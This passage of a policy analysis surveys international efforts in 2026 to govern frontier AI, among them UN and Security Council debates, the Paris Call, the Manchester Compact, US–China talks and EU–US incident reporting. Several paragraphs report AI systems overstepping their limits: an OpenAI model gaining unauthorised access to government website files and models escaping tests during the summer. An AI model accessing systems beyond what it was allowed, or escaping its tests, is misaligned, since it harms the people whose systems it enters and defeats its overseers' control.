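The dialogue was not designed to produce commitments on frontier risk, and it produced none. In consultations beforehand, governments ranked help with building AI capacity first, while most other groups ranked safety first. Access to AI is the more urgent problem for a country with few data centres, so a forum of 193 governments will tend to spend its time on access. The UN has authorised only one more session, in New York in May 2027.

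### The September appeal and the Security Council

On 21 September Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*. It urges companies to accept independent evaluation and mandatory testing before deployment, and governments to coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents. It also asks UN members to explore a new institution that could set standards, verify compliance and convene states when models cross certain capability thresholds, according to Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026).

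Von der Leyen and the leaders of Germany, Spain, Canada and Australia signed the appeal. By 23 September it had 22 signatories, but not the United States, China, Britain or France (Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026)). The appeal is not binding and does not specify the thresholds. It asks for more than the EU requires, because the EU's Code of Practice allows exceptions to independent evaluation.

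France convened a Security Council debate on AI for 23 September, the day after Trump told the General Assembly that global AI rules were a "globalist scheme". President Emmanuel Macron had said in the Assembly, "We must build the capacity to audit these models", as Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) records. He also said that France intended to compete in frontier AI, which may help explain why he was not an early signatory of an appeal for stricter control. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) describes the debate.

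Sam Altman told the Council that the most important decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone". Dario Amodei asked for a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, common testing standards, better verification and an international system for reporting serious incidents. Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, called for a single set of global principles and said that Britain's institute worked "hand in glove" with the United States (FCDO's *Foreign Secretary Address to the UNSC on Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). Within two days, news broke that Washington had asked developers to withhold models from that institute.

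Kratsios rejected a global regulator. He argued that governments cannot effectively regulate a technology people don't yet fully understand, according to the Hungarian news site 444's *A nagy AI-cégek figyelmeztették a világ vezetői hatalmait* (2026). He wanted each government to build its own expertise and share best practices with others.

His argument is a fair warning against detailed technical rules, which may be obsolete by the time 193 governments agree on them. It does not apply to incident reports or shared tests, because officials would learn about the technology through them. His proposal allows for both, and the institutes' network does roughly what he described.

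### The Paris Call and a deadline from the UN

Macron launched the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it. It promises outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, The Next Web reported. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

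The Paris Call is weaker on outside checks than the White House Accord, which requires every signatory to hire an external auditor or evaluator. OpenAI and Anthropic signed both, Google and Meta signed only the Accord, and Microsoft signed only the Paris Call. Neither document carries a penalty, so a company could choose whichever suited its relations with each government.

The promise to share alerts may be the more useful part, because the Accord's text contains nothing like it. The value of the alerts depends on who receives them and how soon. A warning sent only to six governments would not have reached most of the organisations affected by the summer's test escapes.

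António Guterres called in September for a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. On 23 November he asked governments to agree on one within a year, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). His term as secretary-general ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor will have to pursue it. Experts at the July meeting that Tanner and colleagues describe had already doubted that the UN would achieve much unless the United States and China cooperated on specific problems.

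### Congress and the Manchester Compact

Von der Leyen's other possible partner in Washington is the new Congress, which Democrats will control from January. If Congress required developers to report incidents, using categories close to those in the EU's Code, a developer could send nearly the same report to both governments without a formal agreement between them. But the president conducts foreign relations and could veto the bill, and lawmakers who support the EU's rules on AI models may still oppose its fines on Google.

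Britain is seeking an agreement on AI through the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States, China and the EU. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" for Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. It would cover human control of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and spreading the technology's benefits. Burnham warned that AI might soon begin improving itself without human direction, according to the UK Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (2026).

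Burnham takes over the presidency from Trump in Miami in December, but the leaders will not meet in Manchester until November 2027, which he told members of parliament would be too late to agree on safeguards. The Greek news site Enikos, drawing on Politico's reporting, describes hurried preparation, with Burnham's team still working on the four principles the weekend before he presented them. Tim Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer who chairs a parliamentary group on AI, thought the principles needed much more work.

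Some British officials have a more modest plan in two steps. The first is a set of technical standards that companies would largely supervise themselves, and many are already under discussion. The second is a formal agreement on regulation, which the officials expect the United States, China or both to resist. The first step is realistic because American companies have already accepted something similar in the White House Accord. But if Britain stops there, the Compact would add little for developers that already follow the EU's Code.

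Britain's own practice also weakens its proposal. Burnham wants independent verification of developers, but his own institute tests models only when developers agree. He indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Waiting makes it easier to keep Washington involved, but it also means Britain is asking other governments for commitments it has not yet written into its own law.

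### Washington and Beijing

The White House has been more willing to discuss AI risk with China than with the UN. The Straits Times reported in *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* that senior American and Chinese officials met on 20 September and promised further talks on AI safety. Xi Jinping visited the White House four days later. The United States then announced a bilateral AI dialogue and a channel for incidents, Axios reported.

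Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were necessary but gave no details, according to Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). China said AI should stay "always under human control". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must take part in military decisions made with AI, but neither government put that in a written statement after the talks, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026).

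These talks matter more than most of the summits because an agreement between the United States and China would cover roughly nine-tenths of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers. The UN's scientific panel found that the United States has about 75% of that capacity and China about 15%. European leaders would benefit from an agreement if it worked.

No European government takes part in the dialogue between Washington and Beijing. If a Chinese model broke into European systems through an American cloud service, the two capitals could discuss it through their channel before anyone told Brussels. Neither side has published the channel's purpose. The term "human control" settles little, because the September appeal, Burnham's principles and the Chinese statement all use some version of it without including a way to check it.

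### Whether separate reports are enough

One view is that the EU and the United States don't need an agreement, because companies can report to each government separately. OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about their July incidents before they told the public, without diplomats arranging it. The AI Office can also demand documents from them even if the White House objects. Negotiating could even leave Europe worse off, because the administration might ask for lighter enforcement of the AI Act in return for access to models, and the Commission would be bargaining under the threat of tariffs.

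The case for an agreement starts with the weaknesses of company reports. In September Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, disclosed that an OpenAI model had gained unauthorised access to files on a government website. According to 444, OpenAI had told his government months later, in an email to a general address. Australia had to rely on the company to report the incident even though it belongs to the institutes' network and the Five Eyes.

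A company also can't report what it hasn't noticed, as OpenAI showed in July, or what it isn't allowed to disclose. If the National Security Agency found a dangerous ability that a developer's own tests missed, the AI Office would read a reassuring report and have no reason to doubt it. The office might receive no report at all on a model that never goes on sale in Europe. Separate reports work fairly well for released products but badly for unreleased models of the kind that did most of the damage in July.

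Kyriakos Pierrakakis, who chairs the euro-area finance ministers, said in May that Europe did not have "the luxury of not trying to establish channels of communication" with Washington. A useful channel could be narrow. The AI Office and CAISI could promise to warn each other within a day or two when a model harms someone in the other's territory, use the same categories for incidents, and test the same model by the same method. None of this would require the United States to accept the AI Act or the EU to weaken it. The White House would find it hard to object in principle, since it has agreed to an incident channel with China.

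Such a channel would have had little effect on the June export order. A government can cut off foreign users regardless of what its testers have promised, and only a commitment from the White House would protect European customers. Trump is unlikely to give one, and a later president could withdraw it. Europeans who want their own developers and data centres have the stronger argument on access to models.

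The Commission would need a mandate from the member governments to negotiate a binding agreement. EU leaders held their first in-depth discussion of AI only in November, in Dublin, and will return to the subject on 5 February 2027, according to The Brussels Times. The Super Intelligence Force's report to Trump is due about a week after that meeting.
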